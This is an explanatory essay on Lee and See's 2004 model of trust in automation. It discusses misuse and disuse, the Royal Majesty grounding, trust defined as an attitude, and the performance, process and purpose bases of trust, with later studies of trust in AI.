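# Lee and See's model of trust in automation: performance, process and purpose

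## The problem the 2004 review set out to solve

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit them, trust in automation means a person's attitude towards a system that acts on their behalf, such as an autopilot, a factory controller or a navigation aid. In spring 2004, the journal *Human Factors* published a long review of the subject by John D. Lee and Katrina A. See, *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. Its main contribution is a model of how trust forms, how it affects whether people use a system, and how the results of that choice change their trust. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted and revised the model.

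### Automation and the person who supervises it

Lee and See define automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes document-retrieval programs and pump controllers as well as robots.

In most of these settings a person stays in charge, though the job has changed. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the change on ships' bridges. A watch officer once gathered information about the surroundings and used it to steer. On an automated bridge, the officer is "out of the control loop" and mostly monitors equipment, but still has to judge when to take manual control. The alternative is reliance, which means letting the automation act or following its output. Lee and See treat reliance as all-or-nothing. They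 admit that real systems have many modes and that people often rely on them by degrees, but they keep the simplification because it makes the subject easier to discuss.

An operator can make two kinds of mistake in deciding whether to rely on automation, which Parasuraman and Riley named in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation where it is not good enough, and disuse is rejecting it where it is good enough. Both terms compare what the person does with what the machine can do at the time, so switching off a faulty controller is not disuse. A bad outcome does not always prove misuse, since relying on an imperfect system can be the right policy even though it will produce some errors. Lee and See write that people who misuse automation "inadvertently violate critical assumptions", meaning that they unknowingly run the system outside the conditions it depends on.

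Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the hours when nothing is wrong. Operators will hear about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and many will stop heeding the alarm. The designer's mistake was to set its sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for how people will perform alongside it. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Lee and See kept only misuse and disuse, and their model begins with the automation already in place.

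### Two accidents and a paper mill

Lee and See open with two cases of misuse and one of disuse. In one of the misuse cases, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The review describes the crash in one sentence, without a place or date, and cites a trade-press article, Aviation Week's *Airbus Seeks to Keep Pilot, New Technology in Harmony* (1995). The example illustrates the problem but can't support much beyond that.

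The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is far better documented. The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, around noon on 9 June 1995, bound for Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB, the cable to its GPS antenna separated within the first hour or so. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and, on this ship, made no correction for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check whether the receiver had marked its data as invalid, so it kept steering by the estimated positions, and the map on the console looked the same as always. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. At 22:25 the next day, it ran onto a shoal about 10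 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Lee and See say the drift lasted 24 hours. According to the NTSB report they cite, the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage.

The officers had several ways to detect the error. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but used coordinates from the same GPS receiver. Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, apparently worked throughout, and regular comparison would have exposed the error as the ship drew further off course. An alarm was set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres, but both now used the same speed and heading data, so the positions matched and the alarm did not sound. In the last hours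 the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, although glare kept him from confirming this by sight. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

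The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its finding of probable cause. It also listed inadequate training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and in its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The investigators noted that the GPS had worked reliably for three and a half years, so the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source of position. That explanation makes the crew look less careless. The case closely fits Lee and See's definition of misuse, because the officers relied on the critical assumption that the positions came from satellites, which stopped being true soon after the ship left port. But the officers' attitude is not a complete explanation, because an alarm that lasted one second and sounded in another part of the bridge also contributed to the grounding.

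The example of disuse comes from Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the benefits the equipment could have brought. Lee and See also quote a boiler operator from the same book, who used to judge how a boiler was running by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from them. This kind of disuse causes no accident for investigators to examine, and Lee and See do not estimate how much it cost the mills.

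### Why trust enters the explanation

People tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not. Lee and See's central claim is that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely in practice, and when the situation demands adjustments that no procedure covers. Trust has little influence when a tool is simple and the user understands how it behaves.

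Lee and See start from evidence that people respond to technology socially. They cite studies by Nass and colleagues in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and more tentative phrasing to submissive ones. If people react to computers somewhat as they react to colleagues, the attitudes that affect how colleagues work together may also affect how people work with machines.

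The rest of the argument comes from research on organisations. Trust matters less in a stable hierarchy with a procedure for everything, because the rules remove most of the uncertainty. When teams direct themselves and circumstances change, nobody can supervise everyone, so people rely on trust instead. Lee and See argue that trust likewise becomes more important as automation grows more complex. Sheridan had already suggested in 1975 that trust might mediate relationships between people and automation as it does between people.

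The Royal Majesty shows how impractical full understanding can be. To foresee the failure, a watch officer would have had to know how the GPS receiver marked its data as invalid and whether the autopilot checked the mark. The NTSB found that even the manufacturers of the two devices had made different assumptions about this.

The argument is most open to doubt where it applies findings about trust between people to machines. A machine has no intentions of its own and does not change its behavior in response to how its user regards it, and Lee and See urge caution in extending these findings to automation. They also note that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but still lack the time to engage it.

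### A review without an experiment of its own

*Trust in Automation* is a narrative review. Lee and See arrange existing findings into an argument and draw a conceptual model from it. They report no new experiment and do not pool earlier results statistically. Many articles on trust and reliance had appeared by 2004, several with results that seemed to conflict, and Lee and See knew of no review that brought them together. They wanted to write one that would resolve the conflicts and connect this research with the much larger literature on trust between people.

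Lee and See drew on studies of managers and their staff, sociology, research into romantic relationships, the psychology of attitudes and decisions, and neurology. The neurological work included studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who can still reason but make bad decisions. The evidence on automation came mostly from "microworlds", simplified versions of a real system that an experimenter can control, such as a simulated pasteurisation plant or a driving simulator. Lee and See supplemented it with field observations from cockpits, ships and process plants.

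Lee was then an associate professor of industrial engineering at the University of Iowa and had published experiments on trust with Neville Moray in 1992 and 1994. See had completed a master's degree at Iowa in 2002, focusing on trust in automation, and was an analyst at the company Aptima by the time of publication. The US National Science Foundation funded the work. The journal received the manuscript in August 2002 and accepted it thirteen months later.

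One weakness of the model is that its links rest on separate studies by different researchers using different methods, and some of those studies examined only trust between people. Lee and See call the guidance they derive from it tentative, and they hope the model will lead to more precise hypotheses.

### The model as a loop

Lee and See draw their model as a loop that can start with information about the whole automated system or a single function or mode. This information describes the automation's performance (what it does), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). A person can form beliefs from it by analysis, by analogy with familiar categories, rules and reputations, or by feeling, which Lee and See consider the most influential.

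The operator's beliefs about the automation produce trust, the attitude that it will help the person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Trust combines with other considerations, such as a heavy workload, the perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand, to produce an intention to rely on the automation. The operator then relies on it unless time runs out or the operator configures the system wrongly. How well the automation performs depends on its design and on conditions such as weather and maintenance. A display shows part of its behaviour, which gives the operator new information and starts the cycle again.

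Context affects the trust loop at several points. People hear gossip about a system and learn of its reputation before they use it, and some are more inclined to trust from the start. Culture and organisational structure also matter.

Lee and See want trust to match what the automation can do, not simply to increase. They describe this match by calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to the automation's capability. Resolution is how much trust differs when capability differs. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode, and how quickly it follows changes over time or across situations.

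The last leg of the Royal Majesty's voyage is an example. The equipment had performed well for years, and the officers had a clear map display. They believed the GPS was better than any other position instrument on board, and they let the autopilot steer by it. The autopilot then steered by dead reckoning while the ship drifted, but the console still showed the ship on its planned track, so each look at the map gave the officers another reason to carry on. On this reading, the failure lies at the display, where the officers never took in the change in the automation's behaviour. Nobody measured the officers' trust during the voyage, and the NTSB inferred what they had believed about the equipment from their conduct and testimony.

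## Trust as an attitude, distinct from belief, intention and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust, a state of mind, from reliance, an action, and hold that many factors can affect whether one leads to the other. If they are right, it is risky to infer what people think of a system from how they use it. The investigators of the Royal Majesty grounding relied partly on this kind of inference to work out what the officers thought of the GPS.

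### What the definition requires

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent is a person or a piece of automation that acts on the world on someone's behalf. The goals belong to the person who trusts. An inspector who tests a ship's autopilot in dock may judge it excellent, but he does not need it to take him anywhere, so by this definition he neither trusts nor distrusts it. Uncertainty means the person cannot be sure the agent will succeed, and vulnerability means the person stands to lose something if it fails.

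The most important word in Lee and See's definition of trust is "attitude", which they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, for whom an attitude is an evaluation of one's beliefs that has feeling in it. An officer's belief that the GPS has worked for three and a half years is information. He trusts the GPS when that information, along with whatever else he knows, leaves him feeling that it will get him to Boston. Belief and trust are hard to separate here, because an attitude "that" something will happen sounds much like an expectation, and several of the older definitions that Lee and See collect call trust an expectation.

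Trust in this sense is also distinct from the personality trait of being trusting. Rotter argued in 1967 that some people are lastingly more trusting than others, and his questionnaire does detect such differences. Lee and See accept that the trait influences how much a person trusts at first, when the situation is ambiguous, but they expect its influence to fade with experience. The trait has been a poor predictor of how people handle automation. In a 1993 experiment they cite, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper on AI assistance, also cites earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance.

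### The argument for calling trust an attitude

By 2004, researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to act, and as a person's vulnerability after acting. Lee and See used Ajzen and Fishbein's framework to choose among these definitions.

1. Beliefs supply information, an attitude evaluates those beliefs, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.
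2. Other factors act at every link. Experience and the available information shape beliefs, workload and self-confidence help to form the intention, and lack of time can block the behaviour.
3. An intention to rely therefore reflects workload and self-confidence as well as trust, and reliance itself also reflects time pressure.
4. A researcher who calls the intention or the behaviour "trust" will credit trust with effects that belong to those other factors.

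They conclude that the word should name the attitude, which stands between beliefs about the automation and the intention to rely on it.

Defining trust as an attitude is a convention, and its value depends on whether researchers can measure belief, attitude, intention and reliance separately. They can observe reliance directly, but separating belief from attitude is harder because questionnaires often mix the two.

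### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

The main rival to Lee and See's definition comes from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Lee and See acknowledged that this was the most widely accepted definition at the time, and they borrowed its emphasis on vulnerability for their own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, still defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, and it defines reliance as acting on the advice. However, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lee and See's definition is now the most common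 in research on trust in AI.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions when something other than the automation affects a person's willingness to rely on it. Suppose two pilots think equally well of an autopilot. One has three other jobs to do and is willing to hand over control, while the other is idle and would rather fly. Under Lee and See's definition, they trust the autopilot equally and differ in workload. Under the willingness definition, the busy pilot trusts it more, even though the difference doesn't come from the autopilot or her opinion of it.

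Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, tried to reconcile trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. In their model, a person weighs the attitude, which they rename perceived trustworthiness, against perceived risk, and the result is the intention. A driver may express the attitude by saying that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but then stay on her usual road because she does not intend to follow it. The model also explains how someone with an accurate view of a system can still use it wrongly. A driver who knows that her outdated navigation system is mediocre may follow it anyway because she underrates her own judgement of the traffic.

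The reconciliation has two weak points. Wisniewski and colleagues put every attitude that does not concern the AI system under "perceived risk", including self-confidence, workload and effort, so their model merges causes that Lee and See wanted to keep separate. They also have to reinterpret Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who wrote that a person compares the level of trust with the level of perceived risk and takes the risk if trust is greater. On a plain reading, trust is an input to that comparison. Wisniewski and colleagues take "trust" in that passage to mean perceived trustworthiness, which lets them treat trust as the result. Despite these weaknesses, a study should still state whether it has measured trust as the input or as the result.

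### Testing the definition on hard cases

Suppose an operator trusts an automatic controller and intends to switch it on, but an emergency gives her four seconds to act and the controller takes ten to set up. She trusts the controller but does not rely on it, so anyone who equates trust with reliance would wrongly conclude that she distrusts it. The case is consistent with the willingness definition, since she is willing to use the controller. Lee and See report a proposal to give automation final authority over such time-critical actions, which would address the shortage of time without requiring any change in her trust.

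An operator whose employer orders him to use a system he does not trust is in the opposite position. He relies on it and, if a researcher asks, will say he intends to keep using it. His attitude is still unfavourable, so Lee and See's definition correctly classifies the case as reliance without trust. The willingness definition can do so too, because he is willing to use the system in order to keep his job, not because he expects it to perform. A questionnaire about intended use alone would not reveal his lack of trust.

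Circumstances, like orders, can make people rely on automation they distrust. The students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily. They complained that it was "terrible at math" and used it anyway, because at two in the morning they had nobody else to ask. Trust still matters to people in this position. Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), suggests that having to depend on a distrusted system causes stress and may lead people to watch it more closely, to the detriment of their other work. The three correlations she found between trust and visual monitoring averaged −.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less.

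Lee and See's definition is harder to apply to laboratory participants who lose nothing when the automation fails. Read literally, it implies that they cannot trust the system, even if they report that they do, because they are not vulnerable. Scharowski and colleagues adopted the definition partly for its emphasis on risk, but the 1,485 people in their study watched other people's interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated what they saw, so they had little to lose from a bad answer. On a looser reading, the vulnerability may belong to the situation that the attitude is about, rather than to the moment when someone asks about it. A pilot on holiday, for example, still trusts her autopilot. The viewers would then have been reporting how they would regard the AI system if they needed it. Imagined stakes may not affect people as real ones do, though, so ratings of this kind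 are weaker evidence about trust on a ship's bridge.

### Self-confidence, workload and effort

Of the rival causes of reliance, self-confidence has the closest connection with trust. Lee and See summarise experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1994, in which operators whose trust was low and whose self-confidence was high tended towards manual control, and operators with little self-confidence tended towards the automatic controller. Gao and Lee later turned this into a formula, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out. If T is trust and SC is self-confidence, the preference for automation over manual control is

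P = T − SC.

Someone who rates her trust in the automation at 6 out of 10 will lean towards using it if she rates her own skill at 4, and towards doing the job herself if she rates it at 8, so reliance can change while trust stays the same. The difference between trust and self-confidence doesn't show how high either one is, because it is about zero both for a person who has little faith in either option and for a person who is confident of both. In a driving study that Lee and See cite, low trust in automated hazard signs together with low self-confidence put drivers in a double bind and raised their workload.

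The same logic applies to a 1997 study by Kantowitz and colleagues of a car navigation aid that made errors. Lee and See report that the errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who know the streets can navigate well without the aid, so they can more easily stop using it. But their trust also fell further, so the study does not show that self-confidence separately reduced their reliance. Local drivers may also have been better at recognising a bad route.

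Self-confidence can be mistaken independently of trust. Liu, Fuld and Wickens found in 1993 that people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. Calibrating trust better would not necessarily correct such a bias.

Patton notes that in most studies people rely more on automation as their tasks get harder, though a few studies found the opposite. In her own experiments, participants could choose whether to use the automation. In a simulated warehouse, the more participants' trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used it. Making the task harder affected neither their use nor their self-confidence, so the change may have been too slight for them to notice. In a second task, detecting hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a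 third experiment, with the same ships, use depended on how heavy the workload seemed to participants.

Lee and See cite work by Kirlik to show that setting up an automatic mode can take so much attention and time that relying on it is a bad choice, even when the automation is very capable and the operator trusts it. An observer who counted only how often operators switched the automation on would mistake their decision not to use it for distrust.

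### How closely reliance follows trust

If trust guides reliance, people who report more trust should generally rely more. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Most later studies have found much weaker correlations.

Patton gathered 25 correlations between people's ratings of trust and their observed reliance, which she calls dependence. They ranged from −.23 to .71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The weighted mean was .15 in her results and .13 in her discussion, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences in reliance. Her table lists two correlations from Muir and Moray's work, .71 and −.16, each from six people. Three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 study, with 18 people, are all slightly negative. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship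 of trust and dependence*, again found a "quite low" average correlation across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

These correlations compare one person with another, whereas Lee and See's model describes what happens when a given operator's trust rises or falls. People may use a rating scale differently, or differ greatly in their confidence in their own skill, and either would weaken the correlation even if each person relied on the automation more on days when they trusted it more. Following operators over time gives a much closer fit. Lee and See report that the equation Lee and Moray fitted to such data in 1994 accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in patterns of reliance. Some of that may be due to inertia, the tendency to carry on as before,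 which the same analysis detected. The low average therefore does not refute the model, but an employer can learn very little from a trust questionnaire about which members of a crew are likely to rely on the automation too much.

Recent experiments with AI systems fall between these extremes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust ratings correlated at .425 with following the AI system's advice and accounted for 18 per cent of the variance. The scale covered both intentions and beliefs, and the researchers interpreted it as a measure of "subjective reliance". By Lee and See's argument, such a scale should correlate more strongly with behaviour, because intentions are closer to behaviour than attitudes are. The paper also reports negative correlations within each of three explanation conditions, two of them at −.35. The pooled correlation can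 still be positive if the groups differ in their averages, so the .425 is a poor guide to individuals.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated several kinds of trust in a conversational AI system and measured whether participants changed their approval of an expert after talking to it. Of these, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, with a standardised coefficient of .209. Participants' stance before the conversation had a larger coefficient, .479. With each version of the system, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants moved from approval to rejection.

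Other studies measure intention but not behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues predicted people's intention to rely on AI. This supports the link from attitude to intention but doesn't show whether people then did what they intended.

### The charge of folk psychology

In *Human factors and folk models*, published the same year as Lee and See's review, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) attacked the practice of explaining operators' behaviour by inferred states of mind. Their example was complacency, a supposed loss of vigilance in people who supervise automation. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could prove them wrong, and that researchers apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted the field to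 pay less attention to uncertain mental states and more to the characteristics of human performance.

The charge of circularity applies to trust whenever reliance is the only evidence for it. For example, it is circular to say that the officers of the Royal Majesty kept steering by the GPS because they trusted it too much if the only evidence of that trust is that they kept steering by it. *The danger of losing situation awareness*, a later paper in the dispute, makes the same charge against a model that links complacency to attention and to loss of situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on).

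Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness against criticism in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, supplemented by computational models. They maintained that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence could falsify claims about them.

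The reply is convincing where researchers measure trust separately from reliance, as Lee and See's definition requires. The idea that more trusting people rely more on automation can then be tested and could prove false. Patton and Wickens's review found that it was barely supported on average, although Wickens had helped to defend the concept of trust in 2008.

Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still partly applies to the looser claim that trust guides reliance without determining it. Almost any result can fit this claim, because exceptions can be explained by self-confidence, workload, effort, risk or time. The claim becomes testable when someone specifies in advance how these causes combine, as Gao and Lee did with trust minus self-confidence (T − SC). That formula would be wrong if people with equal trust relied on automation equally often regardless of their self-confidence.

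## What performance, process and purpose mean

Lee and See's model includes three kinds of information about automation: what it does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Lee and See call these the bases of trust, and took the three terms from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant.

### Three questions about one system

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front. A driver deciding whether to trust it can ask about its performance, process and purpose.

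Performance covers the automation's present and past operation, including its reliability, predictability and ability to achieve the operator's goals. A driver who has used cruise control on the same motorway for a year and seen it keep a safe gap every time has information about its performance. Lee and See tie performance to particular tasks and situations, so a year of dry motorway driving is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a mountain road in snow. If the driver is in a hurry and the system leaves such wide gaps that other cars keep cutting in, it performs poorly for her, even if an engineer would find nothing wrong with it.

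Process is the degree to which the automation's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Suppose the cruise control measures distance by radar and ignores stationary objects to avoid braking for every road sign. A driver who knows this can work out, even if the system has never failed, that the method suits flowing traffic but is dangerous where a queue has stopped around a bend.

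Purpose is the degree to which someone is using the automation within the range its designers intended, and it also covers why they built it. If the manufacturer built the cruise control to spare drivers effort on motorways, a driver who relies on it in a street full of cyclists is using it outside that range. Lee and See add that purpose often affects trust only if the designers have told the operator what they intended. The operator can also have a false belief about the purpose, for example by believing a salesman's claim that the system "prevents crashes".

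### Attributional abstraction and level of detail

In psychology, "attribution" means the way people explain behaviour by its causes. Lee and See arrange the bases on a scale of attributional abstraction, which runs from observable behaviour to the intentions behind it. Performance is at the concrete end. With process, a person moves from judging particular actions to judging the kind of agent that produced them, so trust is "in the agent and not in the specific actions of the agent". A driver who says that the car braked well behind that lorry is talking about performance. If she says that it brakes well because it tracks the speed of the vehicle in front, she is talking about process. Purpose is the most abstract because people cannot observe intentions directly. People also infer one basis from another, for example when they guess how a system works from a run of good results.

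Lee and See's other scale, level of detail, describes how specific the object of trust is. A person can trust a whole automated system, one of its functions, part of a function, or a single mode. In the car, these might be the full set of driver aids, the cruise control, its distance-keeping, and the mode that handles stop-and-go traffic. Any of the three bases can apply at any of these levels. A driver may know why the manufacturer fitted the driver aids as a set, and have a year's experience of cruise control at motorway speeds, but know nothing about the stop-and-go mode.

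Lee and See take this scale from research on trust between people, which distinguishes trust in human nature and institutions, trust in one's acquaintances, and trust in a particular person. They cite Couch and Jones (1997), who found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. They also cite evidence that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether it seems supportive and just. If trust in machines works the same way, someone's trust in a manufacturer is a poor guide to their trust in one of its products. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, draw a similar distinction from research on the web, where people may trust the web in general, a site, or a single message. They warn that users cannot always distinguish between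 these.

The Royal Majesty's officers had good reason to think their GPS receiver was reliable overall, but nearly all their experience of it came from its satellite mode. That experience gave them very little basis for judging the dead-reckoning mode, which the receiver was in when the ship ran aground.

### How the review sorts earlier lists

Researchers had been listing the qualities that make people trustworthy for decades before Lee and See published their model in 2004. Lee and See collect fourteen of these lists in a table and assign every quality to performance, process or purpose. The best-known list is from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 reduced the qualities to ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the skills that make someone effective in a given area. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is the extent to which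 the other party's motives align with the truster's.

Four more lists come from varied sources. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's 1985 list is about close relationships, and Zuboff's comes from the same study as the paper mill example. Mishra's 1996 list draws on a literature review and interviews with 33 managers. Jennings published the oldest of the four in 1967.

| Earlier list | Performance | Process | Purpose |
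|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Reliability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Mishra | Competency, reliability | Openness | Concern |
| Jennings | None | Predictability, accessibility, availability | Loyalty |

Lee and See conclude that the three bases are a concise set of distinctions that works across many fields. The table only partly supports this. Seven of the fourteen lists contain something for all three bases. Five have nothing under process, and each of those five pairs something like ability with something like motive. For instance, Hovland, Janis and Kelly listed only expertise and the motivation to lie in 1953. The earlier literature therefore gives good support for separating what an agent can do from what it wants, but weaker support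 for treating process as a separate category.

Lee and See sorted the terms into the three categories themselves and give no rule for it, and some of their choices are hard to explain. For example, they count tactfulness as process and congeniality as performance, though other reviewers might easily have done the reverse. Both terms come from a 1993 list by Moorman, Deshpande and Zaltman.

Liao and Sundar describe Lee and Moray as having adapted ability, integrity and benevolence to machines. But Lee and Moray published in 1992, three years before Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed those terms. Lee and See matched the two sets of terms afterwards, which may be why the match is loose in places.

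### Where the definitions strain

The review uses "purpose" to mean both use within the range the designers intended and good will towards the user, a meaning that comes from benevolence. Either can be present without the other. A car maker may want to protect its customers, but a customer may still use the cruise control where it was never meant to work. Someone can also use a free service exactly as its owner intended while the owner uses their data against their interests.

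Process has at least three meanings. Lee and See define it as suitability, or how well the algorithms fit the situation. They then compare it to what Sheridan called understandability, and predict that operators will tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. Process also means consistency, through its link with integrity. A timer that switches the heating on at six every morning is understandable and consistent, but it does not suit a household that has gone on holiday. A more elaborate controller might suit every situation but be too complex for anyone to understand. Telling an operator more about how that controller works could make it more understandable without making it more suitable, so it is unclear whether it would then rate higher on process.

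Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, link process to consistency. They give the example of a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse near human workers. The workers' trust rests on purpose if they believe the robot's makers designed it to operate without harming them, on performance if they think it has enough control and dexterity to do so, and on process if they think its programming is the right "recipe" for doing so consistently. Their example of a good recipe is highly accurate collision detection, but they explain accuracy as the number of correct results out of all attempts, a success rate that looks much more like performance.

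Lee and See classify predictability inconsistently. In the text of their review, they place it under performance, along with reliability and ability, but in the table row for Jennings they put it under process. They also count reliability as performance in Mishra's list but consistency as process in a 1984 list by Butler and Cantrell, although it is hard to say how a reliable brake differs from a consistent one.

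Predictability differs from ability in ways that matter to users. A cruise control that always brakes two seconds late performs badly but predictably, so a driver can learn to allow for it. Lee and See report experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. According to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024), research on trust between people by Breuer and colleagues found in 2020 that predictability and transparency were dimensions of trustworthiness in addition to ability, integrity and benevolence.

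A later passage of Lee and See's review helps resolve some of these difficulties by distinguishing the bases according to the source of a person's judgement. Performance information comes from direct observation of the system's behaviour, process information from an understanding of its mechanisms, and purpose information from knowledge of its intended use. Predictability is therefore performance information when a driver has learned it by watching the car, and process information when she has worked it out from how the controller operates. The accuracy of the warehouse robot's collision detection is performance information if a person judges it by counting successes. The rule does not resolve the ambiguity between the two meanings of purpose, because a user can know what a product is for without knowing whether its maker wishes her well.

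### The objection that automation has no intentions

Between people, trust based on purpose depends on loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which Lee and See call the most fundamental elements of interpersonal trust. All three require intentions, and Lee and See accept that automation has none. A cruise control, for example, cannot be loyal to its driver or wish her harm. Purpose therefore seems to have nothing to refer to when the trusted party is a machine.

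Lee and See reply that designers build automation for a purpose, so it "embodies the intentionality of the designers". McGrath and colleagues similarly say that benevolence arguably cannot exist without intention, so a person's judgement of a machine's purpose is a proxy for her view of its designer. Lucas and colleagues extend the reply to "implementers", the employers who adopt a machine. A worker can then ask what both the manufacturer and the warehouse company wanted from the robot. Their aims may differ, for instance if the manufacturer fitted cameras to prevent collisions and the company uses them to time the workers' breaks.

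The objection matters much more when purpose means good will, which only something with intentions can have, than when it means the use a system was designed for. A driver can check whether she is using cruise control on the kind of road it was built for without supposing that the car intends anything.

The reply accounts for good will by shifting the driver's trust from the car to the engineers or the company, with the car as evidence of what they wanted. This complicates attempts to study trust in a machine on its own. Liao and Sundar exclude trust in the company behind a system from their model of trust in AI, yet they list "intention benevolence" among the attributes of the AI model. If the intentions belong to the developers, judging the model's benevolence partly means judging the company, which Liao and Sundar wanted to leave out.

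Another answer to the objection is that Lee and See are describing how people form trust, and people can base trust on intentions that do not exist. Lee and See note that people may attribute motives to automation, especially when it has human characteristics such as speech. A driver whose car speaks to her in a warm voice may feel that it cares about her, and that feeling may affect how much she relies on it. This is sound as psychology, but Lee and See also want trust to match what the automation can do, and she cannot learn that from a motive she has imagined. Purpose can help with appropriate trust only if someone has a real intention and that intention affects what the machine does.

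### A recommender that profits from attention

Suppose a video app's provider earns money from advertising and designs the app's recommender, the software that picks the next video, to keep people watching. A user opens the app to learn how to fillet a fish before dinner and is still watching videos an hour later.

The recommender's designers had plenty of intentions for purpose to refer to, so Lee and See's reply holds. However, the two meanings of purpose lead to opposite conclusions. The user has used the recommender just as its designers hoped, but they did not have her dinner in mind. Lee and See predict that operators who know the designers' intent "will tend to trust automation to achieve the goals it was designed to achieve". That may well be true of the user, who could be quite confident that the app will hold her attention. But Lee and See define trust in terms of the goals of the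 person who trusts, so this confidence is not trust by their definition. Their prediction needs the extra assumption that the designer and the user want the same thing.

That assumption was usually reasonable in the settings Lee and See had in mind. An airline buys an autopilot to fly the aeroplane safely, and its pilots want the same. With the recommender, the user needs information about the app's purpose because her experience may not reveal the problem. She may enjoy every video, so the app seems to perform well.

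She may not look for that information. Lucas and colleagues write that users tend to assume a machine's purpose is good and therefore trust it, even when its developers had selfish or malicious aims. They advise workers to be more sceptical. Providers have no reason to correct the assumption. Liao and Sundar point out that the people who build a system also choose the cues by which users judge it, such as its documentation and interface features, and that a malicious provider can use these cues to win undeserved trust. A conflict of interest can give a provider the motivation to lie that Hovland, Janis and Kelly included in their list, so that provider's statement of purpose is weak evidence.

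### A model whose behaviour nobody specified

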